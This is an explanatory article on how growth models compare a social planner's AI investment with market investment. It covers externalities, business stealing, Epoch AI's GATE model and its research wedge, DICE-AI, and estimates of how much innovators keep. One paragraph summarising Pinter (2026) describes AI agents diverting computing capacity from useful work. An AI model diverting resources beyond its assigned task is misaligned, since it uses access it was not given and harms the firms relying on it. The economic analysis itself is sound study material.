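# Planner and market investment in AI growth models

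## Who decides how much is invested in AI: the planner and the market

A growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output this year to its output in later years. People consume part of what they produce and invest the rest in machines, skills or knowledge, which raise later output. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), a survey of Romer's Nobel-winning work on growth, gives the simplest version. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is productivity, which is fixed. Capital changes each year by sY − δK, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Output therefore grows at the rate sA − δ. With A = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows 1 percent a year, and one that invests 30 percent grows 4 percent.

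Those two lines don't determine s, so the modeller has to supply a rule for it. AI growth models need such a rule too. In these models, investment buys chips, data centers and research, which raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it). More effective compute lets AI systems do more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and the extra output can fund more investment. Early differences in investment therefore compound and change the date of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on growth comparable to those of an industrial revolution.

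Some modellers assume that a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, chooses all investment to maximize the welfare of everyone the model counts. Welfare usually means the value people get from consumption, with later years discounted. The planner maximizes u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …, where u(c) is the value of consuming c in a given year and β, a little below one, is the discount factor for each further year of waiting. Since investing a dollar means not consuming it today, the planner keeps investing until the last dollar adds as much to welfare through future consumption as it would if consumed now.

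Other modellers let firms and households decide how much to invest. In a decentralized equilibrium, each pursues its own interest at market prices, and none can gain by changing its decisions alone. A firm in such a model invests until the last dollar adds one dollar to the present value of its own profits.

These two stopping points differ whenever the firm's return differs from society's. Economists use the term "wedge" for the gap between society's return on one more dollar of investment and the investor's. A common cause is an externality, a benefit or cost of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker doesn't take into account.

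### When the market matches the planner

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which no wedge exists. Every buyer and seller takes prices as given, because none is large enough to move them. Markets are complete, so people can trade everything they care about, including goods delivered next year or only if some event occurs. Everyone is well informed, and there are no externalities. An equilibrium is then efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

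To prove this, suppose another arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, what that person would consume must cost more than they can spend, or they would have bought it already. What everyone else would consume must cost at least what they spend now. The total would therefore exceed the value of everything the economy owns and produces. Firms have already chosen the production plans worth the most at those prices, so no feasible plan can supply the new arrangement.

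Efficiency is a weak standard, since an efficient outcome can leave one person with nearly everything. Many growth models set aside the question of distribution by assuming a single representative household. The planner's path and the competitive path are then the same, so solving either problem gives both.

Research breaks the conditions under which the market matches the planner's choice. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) attributes this to ideas being nonrival. Only one factory can use a machine at a time, which makes it rival, but any number of factories can use the same design at once. In Romer's example, a disk drive maker that duplicates its factory and workforce doubles its output using its existing design. If it also doubles its engineering hours and gets a better drive, output triples. AI development uses both kinds of input. A chip can train only one developer's model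 at a time, but a better training algorithm can run in every data center in the world at once.

Doubling the firm's factories and workers alone doubles its output, so by Euler's theorem, paying each of these inputs the value of what it adds at the margin uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the engineers. Price-taking competition would force the firm to sell its drives at the cost of making them, and it would lose its whole research budget. Anyone who pays for research in the hope of profit therefore needs some market power, the ability to charge more than the cost of production. A patent can stop rivals from selling the design, but it can't stop them from learning from it. Such learning is a knowledge spillover, in which one firm's research improves other firms' research or products without payment. Jones concludes that with either market power or spillovers, at least one input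 earns less than it adds to society, and the equilibrium is generally inefficient.

Jones and Williams (1997) point out in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* that some incentives push firms to invest too much in research and others push them to invest too little, and that theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. One incentive to overinvest comes from market power, which lets firms earn profits that rivals can take by winning their customers. This is called business stealing, and the profit taken is no gain to society. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI model that costs $5 to serve and is worth $30 to them. A second developer releases a model worth $32, at the same price and the same cost, and the subscriber switches. The second developer gains $15 a month in profit and the first loses $15, so society gains only the $2 of extra value to the subscriber.

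Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out this effect for firms deciding whether to enter a market. In their example with identical products and straight-line demand, seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. The excess disappears if firms sell at marginal cost, since a firm then loses no profit when a customer leaves. The profit margin that pays for research therefore also rewards firms for taking each other's customers. Mankiw and Whinston also found an opposing effect when products differ: too few firms may enter, because a new product gives buyers value that its seller cannot collect. Their planner can control how many firms enter but not how they price afterwards, so it has less control than the planner in most growth models.

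### A worked example

Suppose that investing I billion dollars in AI gives society a benefit with a present value of 100√I billion dollars. Returns diminish, since four times the investment brings only twice the benefit. The planner maximizes the net gain, 100√I − I. One more dollar of investment adds 50/√I dollars of benefit, which equals one dollar when √I = 50, so the planner invests $2,500 billion. The benefit is $5,000 billion and the net gain is $2,500 billion.

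A firm makes the same kind of calculation with different returns. It captures a share a of the benefit it creates and takes profit from rivals equal to a further share b. It maximizes (a + b)100√I − I, so it invests I = (50(a + b))².

When a = 0.5 and b = 0, the firm captures half of the benefit and invests 625, a quarter of the planner's amount. The other half is uncaptured surplus, the part of an investment's value that goes to users or other firms rather than the investor. At 625, one more dollar would yield $2 for society but only $1 for the firm, so the wedge is $1. Society's net gain at that level is 1,875.

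If b rises to 0.7, the firm invests 3,600. The last dollar invested still returns $1 to the firm but only 83 cents to society. The firm makes a profit of 3,600, its rivals lose 4,200, and users gain 3,000 in uncaptured surplus, so society's net gain is 2,400.

The firm invests more than the planner would exactly when a + b is greater than 1, meaning that business stealing (b) exceeds uncaptured surplus (1 − a). Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, derive the same condition for competing AI developers, assuming that rivals do not change their investment policies in response. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated the two forces together for corporate research in general and found that the gross social returns to research by U.S. firms are at least twice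 the private returns. In the example's terms, that puts a + b at 0.5 or less, though firms in general may be a poor guide to a handful of AI developers.

The size of the investment gap is also a poor measure of the loss to society. Investing 1,875 too little reduces society's net gain by 625, while investing 1,100 too much reduces it by only 100. The gap in spending is what matters for when AI reaches a given level of capability, so the effect on timing can be quite different from the effect on net gain.

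So far the investment has affected only investors, rivals and users. Suppose it also harms other people, and the harm is worth a share h of the benefit. The planner now maximizes (1 − h)100√I − I and picks I = (50(1 − h))². With h = 0.2, the planner's choice falls from 2,500 to 1,600. The firm pays for none of the harm, so it invests the same amount as before. It now invests too much if b + h > 1 − a. A firm with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 invests 1,600, which is too little if h is below 0.2, the right amount if h is 0.2, and too much if h is higher.

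The example treats a, b and h as fixed numbers. In real markets they vary with prices, patents and the number of rivals, and much of the disagreement about AI investment concerns their size.

### Three comparisons

A claim that firms invest "too much" needs a benchmark, and writers on AI use three. The first is a planner who counts the gains of firms and users. The second is a cartel, in which all the firms act together to maximize their joint profit. The third is like the first planner but also counts harms to everyone else. The table gives the investment levels chosen in the square-root example, in billions of dollars, with a = 0.5 and all the uncaptured surplus going to users.

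| Taken from rivals (b) | Harm to others (h) | Firm | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 625 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1,600 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 3,600 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 625 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3,600 | 625 | 1,600 |

There are three positions on how market investment in AI compares with what a planner who counts both firms and users would choose. The first is that the planner's choices can be used to forecast the market's. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, has a planner choose all investment, on the view that this may be reasonable if the key markets are competitive. The second is that markets invest too little, because spillovers and users' gains outweigh business stealing. Romer reached this conclusion in his own model, where too little skilled labor goes into research. The third is that competition for the lead makes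 firms invest too much, because AI development resembles a contest in which firms spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers do not get their spending back.

A cartel ignores b, because what one member takes from another is no gain to the group. It also has no reason to count what users gain, so it invests (50a)², or 625. If some of the uncaptured surplus reached other firms as spillovers, say 0.2 of the benefit, the cartel would count that too and invest 1,225. (A real cartel would probably also raise prices and so change a, which the example ignores.) The second row of the table can cause confusion, because a firm that invests 1,600 spends far more than the cartel would but far less than the planner would. Evidence that firms invest more than is in their joint interest therefore doesn't show that they invest more than is best for society.

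Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms automate too much because displaced workers spend less, and each firm bears only part of the lost sales its layoffs cause. They compare the market's automation rate separately with the rate that maximizes the owners' total profit and with the rate chosen by a planner who weighs workers' income against profit. Firms automate more than would maximize even the owners' total profit, so the argument does not depend on concern for workers.

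*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models catastrophic harm without a full social planner. It studies the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk created by one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. This externality is the basis for the view that shared catastrophic risk calls for slower investment than firms choose. Gan's benchmark is a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff. The rule includes the labs' own losses, since a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake, but it omits what users would gain from earlier AI and what people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe. Gan notes that the rule is therefore not a social optimum. Counting users' gains would favor a faster pace, while counting outsiders' losses would favor a slower one.

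*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) compares the market with a planner who counts harms. AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work, and total diversion across the economy raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms. Each investor takes that probability as given. With one sector, firms may install too much AI capacity, as in the last row of the table. In an example with two sectors, the result reverses. More capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws that other sector's agents back to useful work, and total diversion falls. The square-root example assumes that harm grows with investment, but where more investment reduces harm, a planner who counts it may want more investment than the market provides.

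## The view that a planner's path is a usable forecast

The leading model in which a planner chooses AI investment is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the feedback loop between AI investment and output as central to the model. The planner's path is a forecast only to the extent that real developers and investors would choose roughly what the planner chooses.

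### What the planner chooses

The planner maximizes

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

over all future years. This is the discounted sum of yearly welfare again, in continuous time. Consumption per person is c(t), the discount rate β is 5 percent a year by default, and n is population growth, 0.25 percent a year. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by 63 percent.

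Each year the planner divides world output, about $110 trillion at the start, among five uses: consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), computing hardware, hardware research and software research. It also divides effective compute between training new models and running existing ones, and assigns human workers and the compute used for running models to particular tasks.

Research spending raises two kinds of efficiency. Hardware efficiency, H, is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year. Software efficiency, S, is how much a unit of computation achieves compared with 2025 algorithms. Their growth rates are

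g_H = θ_H · H^(−φ_H) · I_H^(λ_H)

g_S = θ_S · S^(−φ_S) · I_S^(λ_S)

where I_H and I_S are yearly spending on each kind of research. The exponent φ makes progress slower as efficiency rises, because the easier improvements come first. The exponent λ sets how strongly spending speeds progress up. The constant θ makes the equations match recent growth, which GATE puts at 27.5 percent a year for hardware and 70 percent for software. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling software research spending would raise that 70 percent to 77 percent. GATE also multiplies each growth rate by a factor that shrinks to zero as efficiency nears a technical limit.

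Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. About 30 percent of computing hardware wears out each year. Fast expansion is expensive because chip factories and their suppliers take years to build. If new hardware in a given year equals a fraction x of the existing stock, its cost is the normal price multiplied by [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / (8x) at the default settings. A planner that buys half the existing stock in a year pays 3.75 times the normal price, and one that buys as much as the whole existing stock pays ten times. Any very large investment figure from GATE therefore partly reflects the higher prices caused by fast expansion.

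GATE then converts computing power into automation, starting with 10 percent of tasks automated. The share begins to rise once the largest training run passes about 10^30.5 operations of effective compute, and it reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. In the model, the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25. Letting AI systems work longer on each problem can substitute for up to about 300 times more training. The 10^36.5 figure is very uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

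In GATE, output depends on ordinary capital and on labor across all tasks. An AI system can fully replace a human in any automated task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much automating the others raises output. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labor for half of all tasks. At the default settings, the economy's total labor input would be 2.9 times as large if human workers stayed in their old tasks, and 5.8 times as large if they all moved to the tasks that AI couldn't do. Partial automation is therefore very valuable, and the planner foresees that value decades ahead.

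### Why the modellers chose a planner

GATE uses a planner to avoid taking a position on the structure of the markets that affect AI development. A market version of the model would need to specify how many developers compete, what they charge and how each responds to its rivals, and there is little evidence for any particular choice. A planner's problem is also easier to solve. The computer starts with a guess at every decision over a long horizon, usually 160 years, and adjusts the guess until welfare stops rising.

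The authors' case for reading the planner's path as a forecast depends on the key markets being competitive. They make an exception for research, where they expect the planner to invest substantially more than a market would, because firms capture only a fraction of the benefits.

Leaving out markets makes the forecast harder to test. GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody can compare its path with the expectations built into today's bond yields or chip prices. The GATE paper lists this as a limitation, and its first suggestion for further work is a version with markets.

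Epoch AI, which built the leading planner model, GATE, tells users that the model's outputs are forecasts conditional on its assumptions, not Epoch's own predictions. It also considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. Epoch therefore holds a fairly weak version of the view that a planner's path can serve as a forecast. It expects the loop between investment and automation to operate in real markets, but is much less sure about the loop's size and speed.

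### The research wedge

To bring the planner closer to a market, GATE has an optional setting, the research wedge ξ, which scales down the return the planner sees on hardware and software research. Its default is 8 and its range is 2 to 20. With the wedge switched on, the planner acts as if only I/ξ of its research spending had any effect. It therefore believes that software efficiency grows at the rate

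θ · S^(−φ) · (I/ξ)^λ

What matters for its decision is how much this rate rises with one more dollar of spending. By the chain rule, the derivative is

(1/ξ) · θ · λ · S^(−φ) · (I/ξ)^(λ−1)

which equals the true marginal return multiplied by ξ^(−λ). Research looks less productive than it is, as intended.

The equations that Epoch AI published in March 2025 leave out the first factor, 1/ξ. This omission multiplies the true marginal return by ξ^(1−λ), which is greater than one whenever λ is below one. Taken literally, the equations with a wedge of 10 and the default λ would make the last research dollar look 7.2 times as productive as it is, and the planner would spend more on research. This contradicts the stated purpose of the setting and the text around the equations, so the omission is probably a mistake in the write-up and need not affect the software. Epoch AI's online documentation still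 left out the factor in December 2026.

With the factor restored, the effect on spending follows in two steps. The planner spends on research until the last dollar brings one dollar's worth of progress. Let V be the value of slightly faster progress and treat it as fixed. Then

V · θ · λ · S^(−φ) · I^(λ−1) · ξ^(−λ) = 1

and solving for I shows that research spending is proportional to ξ^(−λ/(1−λ)). If λ were 0.5, a wedge of 10 would cut research spending to a tenth.

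GATE's λ is much lower than that. The paper starts from an estimate of 0.4 for how strongly researchers' labor speeds up progress on Stockfish, a chess program for which unusually good data exist. It multiplies this estimate by 0.35, for how strongly extra money raises the amount of research labor, and gets 0.14 for both hardware and software. (One parameter table gives 0.0625 as the software default, but the accompanying explanation and the calibration of θ both use 0.14.) At 0.14, a wedge of 10 reduces research spending by only 31 percent.

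In the March 2025 account of how the computer solves the model, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ. A third reading is that the marginal return itself is divided by ξ, which makes spending proportional to ξ^(−1/(1−λ)) and the effect far larger. The table shows the effect of a wedge of 10 under each reading, as a multiple of the amount without a wedge.

| Reading of the wedge | Perceived marginal return, λ = 0.14 | Research spending, λ = 0.14 | Research spending, λ = 0.5 |
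|---|---|---|---|
| Published equations, taken literally | 7.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Missing factor restored | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Marginal return divided by ξ | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The difference between the last two rows matters when choosing ξ. The last row is the only one in which a wedge of 10 means that developers capture a tenth of the value of their research. With the missing factor restored, the captured share is ξ^(−λ), so the same wedge means they capture 72 percent, and the whole range from 2 to 20 covers shares from 91 percent down to 66 percent. If society's return on research is twice the firm's, the low end of what Bloom and colleagues found for U.S. companies in general, ξ would have to be about 141.

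It is also unclear whether the wedge lowers the true return to research or only the return the planner perceives. In the March 2025 account of the solution method, the planner first makes its entire plan with the wrong belief about research. The computer then runs that plan with the true equations, so efficiency grows faster than the planner expected, but the planner never revises its plan. This matches a spillover, where the research is as useful as ever but the investor sees only part of the benefit. However, Epoch AI writes in its documentation that the wedge "actually decreases the social returns to investment as well", which it considers quite conservative.

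The two versions give quite different rates of progress. Suppose the wedge is 10, the missing factor is restored, and software efficiency would otherwise grow 70 percent a year. If only the planner's belief is wrong, lower spending reduces that growth to about 66 percent. If research actually is less productive as well, growth falls to about 48 percent. Most of the slowdown in the second case comes from the lower productivity of research, which is unrelated to how much of its value firms capture.

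### How much the planner invests

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (June 2025) that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. They compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. When Epoch AI launched the model three months earlier, it gave a similar figure for the default run, 20 percent of world output or nearly $20 trillion a year, and described it as unrealistic. Epoch AI also reported that investment in computing hardware could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

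The planner invests heavily because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their tasks would produce at least that much value every year. Even a very expensive program can be worthwhile if it brings that gain sooner. The planner also has no reason to wait for revenue, since it knows from the start how the whole process will turn out.

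Potlogea and Ho expected the research wedge to explain part of the gap between this figure and actual investment, but they found that a wedge of 10 hardly changes the planner's AI investment in 2025. This is largely because the wedge, ξ, applies only to research. AI investment in GATE consists of hardware purchases, hardware research and software research, and the planner still counts the full return on every chip it buys.

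If the restored equation is right, the default effect is mild even on research. GATE's starting values for yearly spending are $200 billion on computing hardware, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. If the planner kept those proportions, a 31 percent cut in research spending would lower total AI investment by 11 percent. Under the harsher reading, with the same proportions, total investment would fall by about 32 percent. The simulation shows only a small change, which suggests that either the software uses the milder version or research is a small part of the planner's spending.

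Slower research also affects hardware purchases indirectly, in two directions. If the planner expects chips to improve more slowly, it gains less by waiting, which favors buying now. But slower software progress makes future computing power less useful, which favors buying less.

This result is therefore weak evidence that externalities hardly matter for AI investment. The simulation tests only a modest wedge on one part of the budget. A developer that captures half the value of its AI services would also earn a lower return on the data centers that provide them, and no setting of ξ represents that.

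Uncertainty has a larger effect. In GATE's uncertainty option, the planner doesn't know how much automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho assumed a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually do all of them. Both possibilities look the same until automation passes 30 percent, so the planner can find out which is true only by building enough computing power to pass that point. Together, this uncertainty and a wedge of 10 reduce initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent, which is still far more than anyone was investing in 2025.

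Potlogea and Ho offer several other explanations for the remaining gap. Investors may expect regulation to limit the use of AI or governments to tax unusually high profits from it. Automating physical work may need expensive robots, which GATE leaves out. People may avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate. Investors may also see that the model is wrong in some important way. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation matters most, but they treat the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harms AI might cause.

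The default run that produces the $25 trillion investment figure also has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin, two economists who discussed the model on their podcast, put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, before going through the model in detail. The planner invests that much partly because it expects that growth. If the growth path is implausible, the investment figure is less credible too, and the gap between the planner and the market is weaker evidence about whether the market is making a mistake.

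The broader pattern of fast growth is more robust. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with the wedge, the uncertainty and a ban on workers moving between tasks. World output still grew 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, which is close to the fastest growth that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Benzell and Fradkin were much more hopeful about using a model to plan for different scenarios than about using it for prediction. Benzell started out 90 percent confident that a model like GATE would help planners think about the right scenarios, though he objected to parts of it, including the assumption that every pair of tasks in the economy is equally hard to substitute.

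### When the planner and the market would agree

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and suggested stating the link to markets more directly. If markets are sufficiently complete, Golub writes, the planner's solution is also the market's solution, apart from the externalities of research. Even that exception could disappear if markets for intellectual property were good enough to pay researchers for everything their ideas contribute. This is the first welfare theorem applied to GATE, and it supports leaving hardware purchases without a wedge. Chips are rival, so in a competitive market the owner can rent one out for what it adds to output. (If chipmakers charge far more than their costs, buyers see a lower return than society does, and the match fails there too.)

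Training is harder to fit into this argument. GATE treats a training run as a fixed cost that produces a model anyone can copy and use, so the trained model is nonrival, like Romer's designs. Firms therefore need market power to fund training as much as they do to fund research, but the wedge doesn't apply to training.

GATE also has a single training run for the whole world, and every data center can use the resulting model. In a market, rival developers each train their own models. If four equal developers divide the same amount of training compute, the largest run is a quarter of the size. At the default settings, while automation is rising, this lowers the share of tasks automated by about nine percentage points. A market could therefore spend as much as the planner and still automate fewer tasks.

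Golub also points out that the research wedge could instead act like a subsidy to research. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, firms may overinvest in the short run to get a better claim on future monopoly profits. In GATE, a ξ below 1 would represent this subsidy, but the range the model offers starts at 2, so its standard settings can represent only a market that does too little research.

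Golub's last concern is that AI research could lead to a loss of control over weapons, to biological hazards or to political instability, and that most of this harm would fall on people outside the firms that decide on research. Golub therefore doubts that the world does too little AI research, and thinks slowing down might be good for society. GATE's planner ignores these harms too.

Of these omissions, spillovers make the planner's research spending too high a forecast of the market's, and a race for monopoly profits makes it too low. Leaving out harm makes the planner's path a worse guide to what society should do, but it may improve the forecast because firms also ignore the harm. Golub recommended studying all of these gaps between planner and market as an easy extension of the model and expected they could have large effects on timelines.

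### A second planner model

GATE's very high starting investment could result from its particular assumptions about compute. A planner model with a different purpose offers a partial check. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. The resulting model, DICE-AI, does not include training runs or software efficiency. AI capital and labor produce AI output, which speeds up productivity growth and lets capital replace labor in more tasks.

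In the first of two scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent in 2100 without AI. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the planner's AI investment in 2025. In the industrial revolution case, with climate policy set to maximize welfare, the planner spends $40 billion on reducing emissions that year, which is 0.2 percent of what it invests in AI. AI investment is therefore around $20 trillion, but because both figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from $14 trillion to $30 trillion. In the information technology case, the same calculation gives about $4 trillion, with a wider margin of error.

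The planner in DICE-AI also invests on GATE's scale at once, even though the model's growth rate never comes near GATE's 23 percent. One likely reason is that DICE-AI has no extra cost for expanding quickly, so the planner can buy more AI capital immediately at the normal price. GATE does include such a cost, but its planner expects gains large enough to outweigh it. In both models, investment jumps from actual spending to the planner's starting level. Ye and colleagues first hold AI investment at its observed share of output, so that their model reproduces the standard DICE results, and then let the planner choose how much to invest.

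Without climate damage in the model, the share of output that goes to AI falls after the start and later rises again. The early investment speeds up productivity growth, which gets harder to sustain as ideas become harder to find. The later rise comes from automation, whose full effect on output takes decades to develop.

Unlike GATE, DICE-AI includes a harm from AI investment, since data centers and faster growth both add to emissions. With weak climate policy, warming lowers the future return on AI capital. In the industrial revolution case, the planner then invests 5.1 percent of output in AI in 2100, compared with 12.7 percent if policy keeps warming below 2°C. Ye and colleagues conclude that climate policy and AI investment support each other. A private developer would have little reason to follow the lower investment path, because the damage from its own emissions falls almost entirely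 on others.

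## The view that markets invest too little

GATE's planner invests far more in AI than real markets do. Growth economics gives one reason to expect this gap, since firms keep only part of the value of their research. Epoch AI added the research wedge to GATE for this reason, and Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) makes the same argument about today's AI companies. Most of the evidence for it is about corporate research in general.

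### Four distortions in the market for research

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, combined four distortions in one growth model. Two of them, surplus that firms don't capture and knowledge spillovers to later researchers, lead firms to do too little research. The other two, creative destruction and duplicated research, lead them to do too much.

In creative destruction, a new product replaces an old one and takes over the earlier inventor's profits, which is called business stealing. The prospect of eventually losing these profits to someone else discourages research. But the new inventor's gain comes before the loss, so the net effect is too much research.

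Firms duplicate research when they look for the same invention, as in a patent race. Each firm expects its dollar to be as productive as the average research dollar, but part of an extra dollar pays for repeating someone else's work.

In the model, output is

Y = A^σ · K^κ · L^(1−κ)

where A is the stock of product designs, K is capital and L is labor. Research spending R adds to the stock of designs:

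(1 + ψ) · dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

When researchers duplicate each other's work, λ can be below one, so doubling research spending less than doubles the rate of discovery. If φ is positive, past designs make new ones easier to find. (GATE puts a minus sign before φ, so a positive φ in GATE means progress gets harder.) Each design that adds something new comes with ψ upgrades, which earn profits for the inventor but only replace existing products.

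When the economy grows at a steady rate, firms in the decentralized equilibrium spend this share of output on research:

s_market = κ(1 − 1/m)(1 + ψ)g / [r − g_Y + (1 + ψ)g]

The planner spends

s_planner = λσg / [r − g_Y + (1 − φ)g]

Here m is price divided by cost, g is the growth rate of A, g_Y is the growth rate of output, and r is the real interest rate. In the market formula, κ(1 − 1/m) is the share of output that design owners receive as profit, and a fraction (1 + ψ)g of that profit goes to new designs each year. The denominator converts a year's profit into a present value, allowing for the chance that someone else's upgrade will end the profit.

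The planner values a year's new designs at σg, the extra output they make possible. It ignores upgrades that only replace existing products, so ψ does not appear. It reduces the value of extra research by the factor λ to allow for duplication and uses φ to account for the benefit to later researchers.

### When firms do too little research

Jones and Williams chose most of the parameters to match U.S. data from the second half of the twentieth century. In their main example the real interest rate is 7 percent, which was the average real return on the stock market over the previous century. A design lasts ten years on average, and competition from older products holds prices to about 30 percent above cost. The market spends 6.6 percent of output on research. The table shows how that amount would change if firms took one distortion into account and ignored the other three.

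| Distortion | Effect on research | Change if firms took it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaptured surplus | Too little | +140% |
| Knowledge spillovers | Too little | +16% to +36% |
| Creative destruction | Too much | −24% |
| Duplicated research | Too much | −50% if λ = 0.5 |

The two formulas also show how the distortions combine. With λ at 0.5, removing creative destruction lowers the market's research from 6.6 to 5.1 percent of output. If inventors also collected the whole surplus from their designs, research would rise to 12 percent, and if they also counted the help to later researchers, it would reach 22 percent. Allowing for duplication then halves it to 11 percent, the planner's choice, which is 1.7 times what the market spends. The planner spends 2.6 times as much as the market if there is no duplication (λ = 1) and about the same if λ is 0.25.

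Jones and Williams conclude that firms overinvest only when duplication is extremely strong and the interest rate is very high. With λ at 0.5, the market in this example would match the planner only at an interest rate of about 14 percent. A high rate reduces the present value of the benefit to later researchers, much of which comes far in the future. The model also leaves out imitation and the difficulty of raising money for uncertain projects, both of which would probably discourage research further.

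In this model, more research raises the level of output, so the economy reaches any given level sooner. It does not permanently raise the growth rate, because long-run growth depends on population growth.

### From the measured return to the best amount of research

In their earlier paper, Jones and Williams reached a stronger conclusion without modelling the market at all. Suppose society moves one dollar from consumption to research this year, then cuts next year's research by just enough to bring knowledge back to its original path. The social return is the extra output next year plus the research spending saved. If research takes up a share s of output, this return is

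λσg/s + φg + (g_Y − g)

The first term is the extra output, the second is the benefit of new ideas to later research, and the third is the change in the cost of producing an idea.

Economists usually estimate the return by comparing productivity growth across industries that spend different shares of their sales on research. These estimates include only the first term. When growth is steady, the other two terms add up to (1 − λ)g_Y, which is never negative if λ is at most one. The estimates are therefore slightly too low, by at most the growth rate of output.

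The planner does research until its social return falls to the interest rate r. If ρ is the measured return, this condition gives

best research / actual research = ρ / [r − (1 − λ)g_Y]

The ratio is smallest when λ = 1. With a measured return of 30 percent and an interest rate of 7 percent, it is 0.30/0.07, so the best amount of research is at least four times the actual amount. Even at an interest rate of 14 percent, it would be about twice as much. Most of the return estimates Jones and Williams collected were between 25 and 34 percent for research in an industry's own field, and some were around 100 percent when they included gains to industries that buy the resulting products.

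The same measured return limits how strong duplication can be. Since ρ = λ × (productivity growth)/s, a return (ρ) of 30 percent, research spending (s) of 2.2 percent of output and productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year imply that λ is about 0.5. Jones and Williams treat this as a plausible lower bound for λ.

The ratio of four is well above the 1.7 to 2.6 in the calibrated model because firms in that model do more research. They spend 6.6 percent of output on it, three times what U.S. industry reported, so diminishing returns have already lowered the return on the last dollar to between 9 and 18 percent. The larger ratio therefore depends on the 30 percent estimate being right. That estimate may be too high, because industries with promising technology tend to do more research and would have grown faster anyway. Jones and Williams warn that such problems could bias the estimates.

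### How little innovators keep

Another way to measure uncaptured surplus is to estimate how much of the gain from new technology becomes profit above a normal return on the money invested in innovation. Nordhaus (2004) did this for U.S. nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovator lowers the cost of making something and at first keeps a fraction a of the saving, passing the rest to buyers through a lower price. That fraction shrinks at a rate d each year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea. If productivity grows at a rate h, the average profit margin from innovation settles at a·h/(d − h). Nordhaus used how closely profit margins followed productivity growth to estimate a at about 6 to 10 percent, with a central figure of 7 percent. These estimates assume that d is 20 percent a year, which Nordhaus took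 from patent renewals because the data could not identify both a and d.

If an innovation saves $1 a year forever and the discount rate is 10 percent, the saving is worth 1/0.10 = $10 today. The innovator's share starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 0.07/(0.10 + 0.20), or about 23 cents, which is 2.3 percent of the total.

Nordhaus also allows for economic growth of 3 percent a year, which makes the saving grow over time. Society's gain is then 1/0.07 and the innovator's is 0.07/0.27, which lowers the innovator's share to 1.8 percent. Nordhaus reports 2.2 percent, with a range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent, but doesn't show the final step of the calculation. The eight main estimates of initial capture average 8.3 percent, and using 8.3 percent instead of 7 percent for initial capture gives 2.2 percent.

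Underinvestment depends on the projects that firms reject, and therefore on the return to the next dollar. The low share is an average over completed projects, so it doesn't mean that firms do only a small fraction of the research they should. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on a project that creates a surplus of $50 million after costs. The firm recovers its spending and keeps $1.1 million of the surplus, or 2.2 percent. If no other project is worth doing, there is no underinvestment. Now suppose a second project would also cost $1 million and would create a surplus of $20 million after costs, but the firm would recover only half its cost. The firm rejects the project and society loses the $20 million, but the average share on completed projects is still 2.2 percent.

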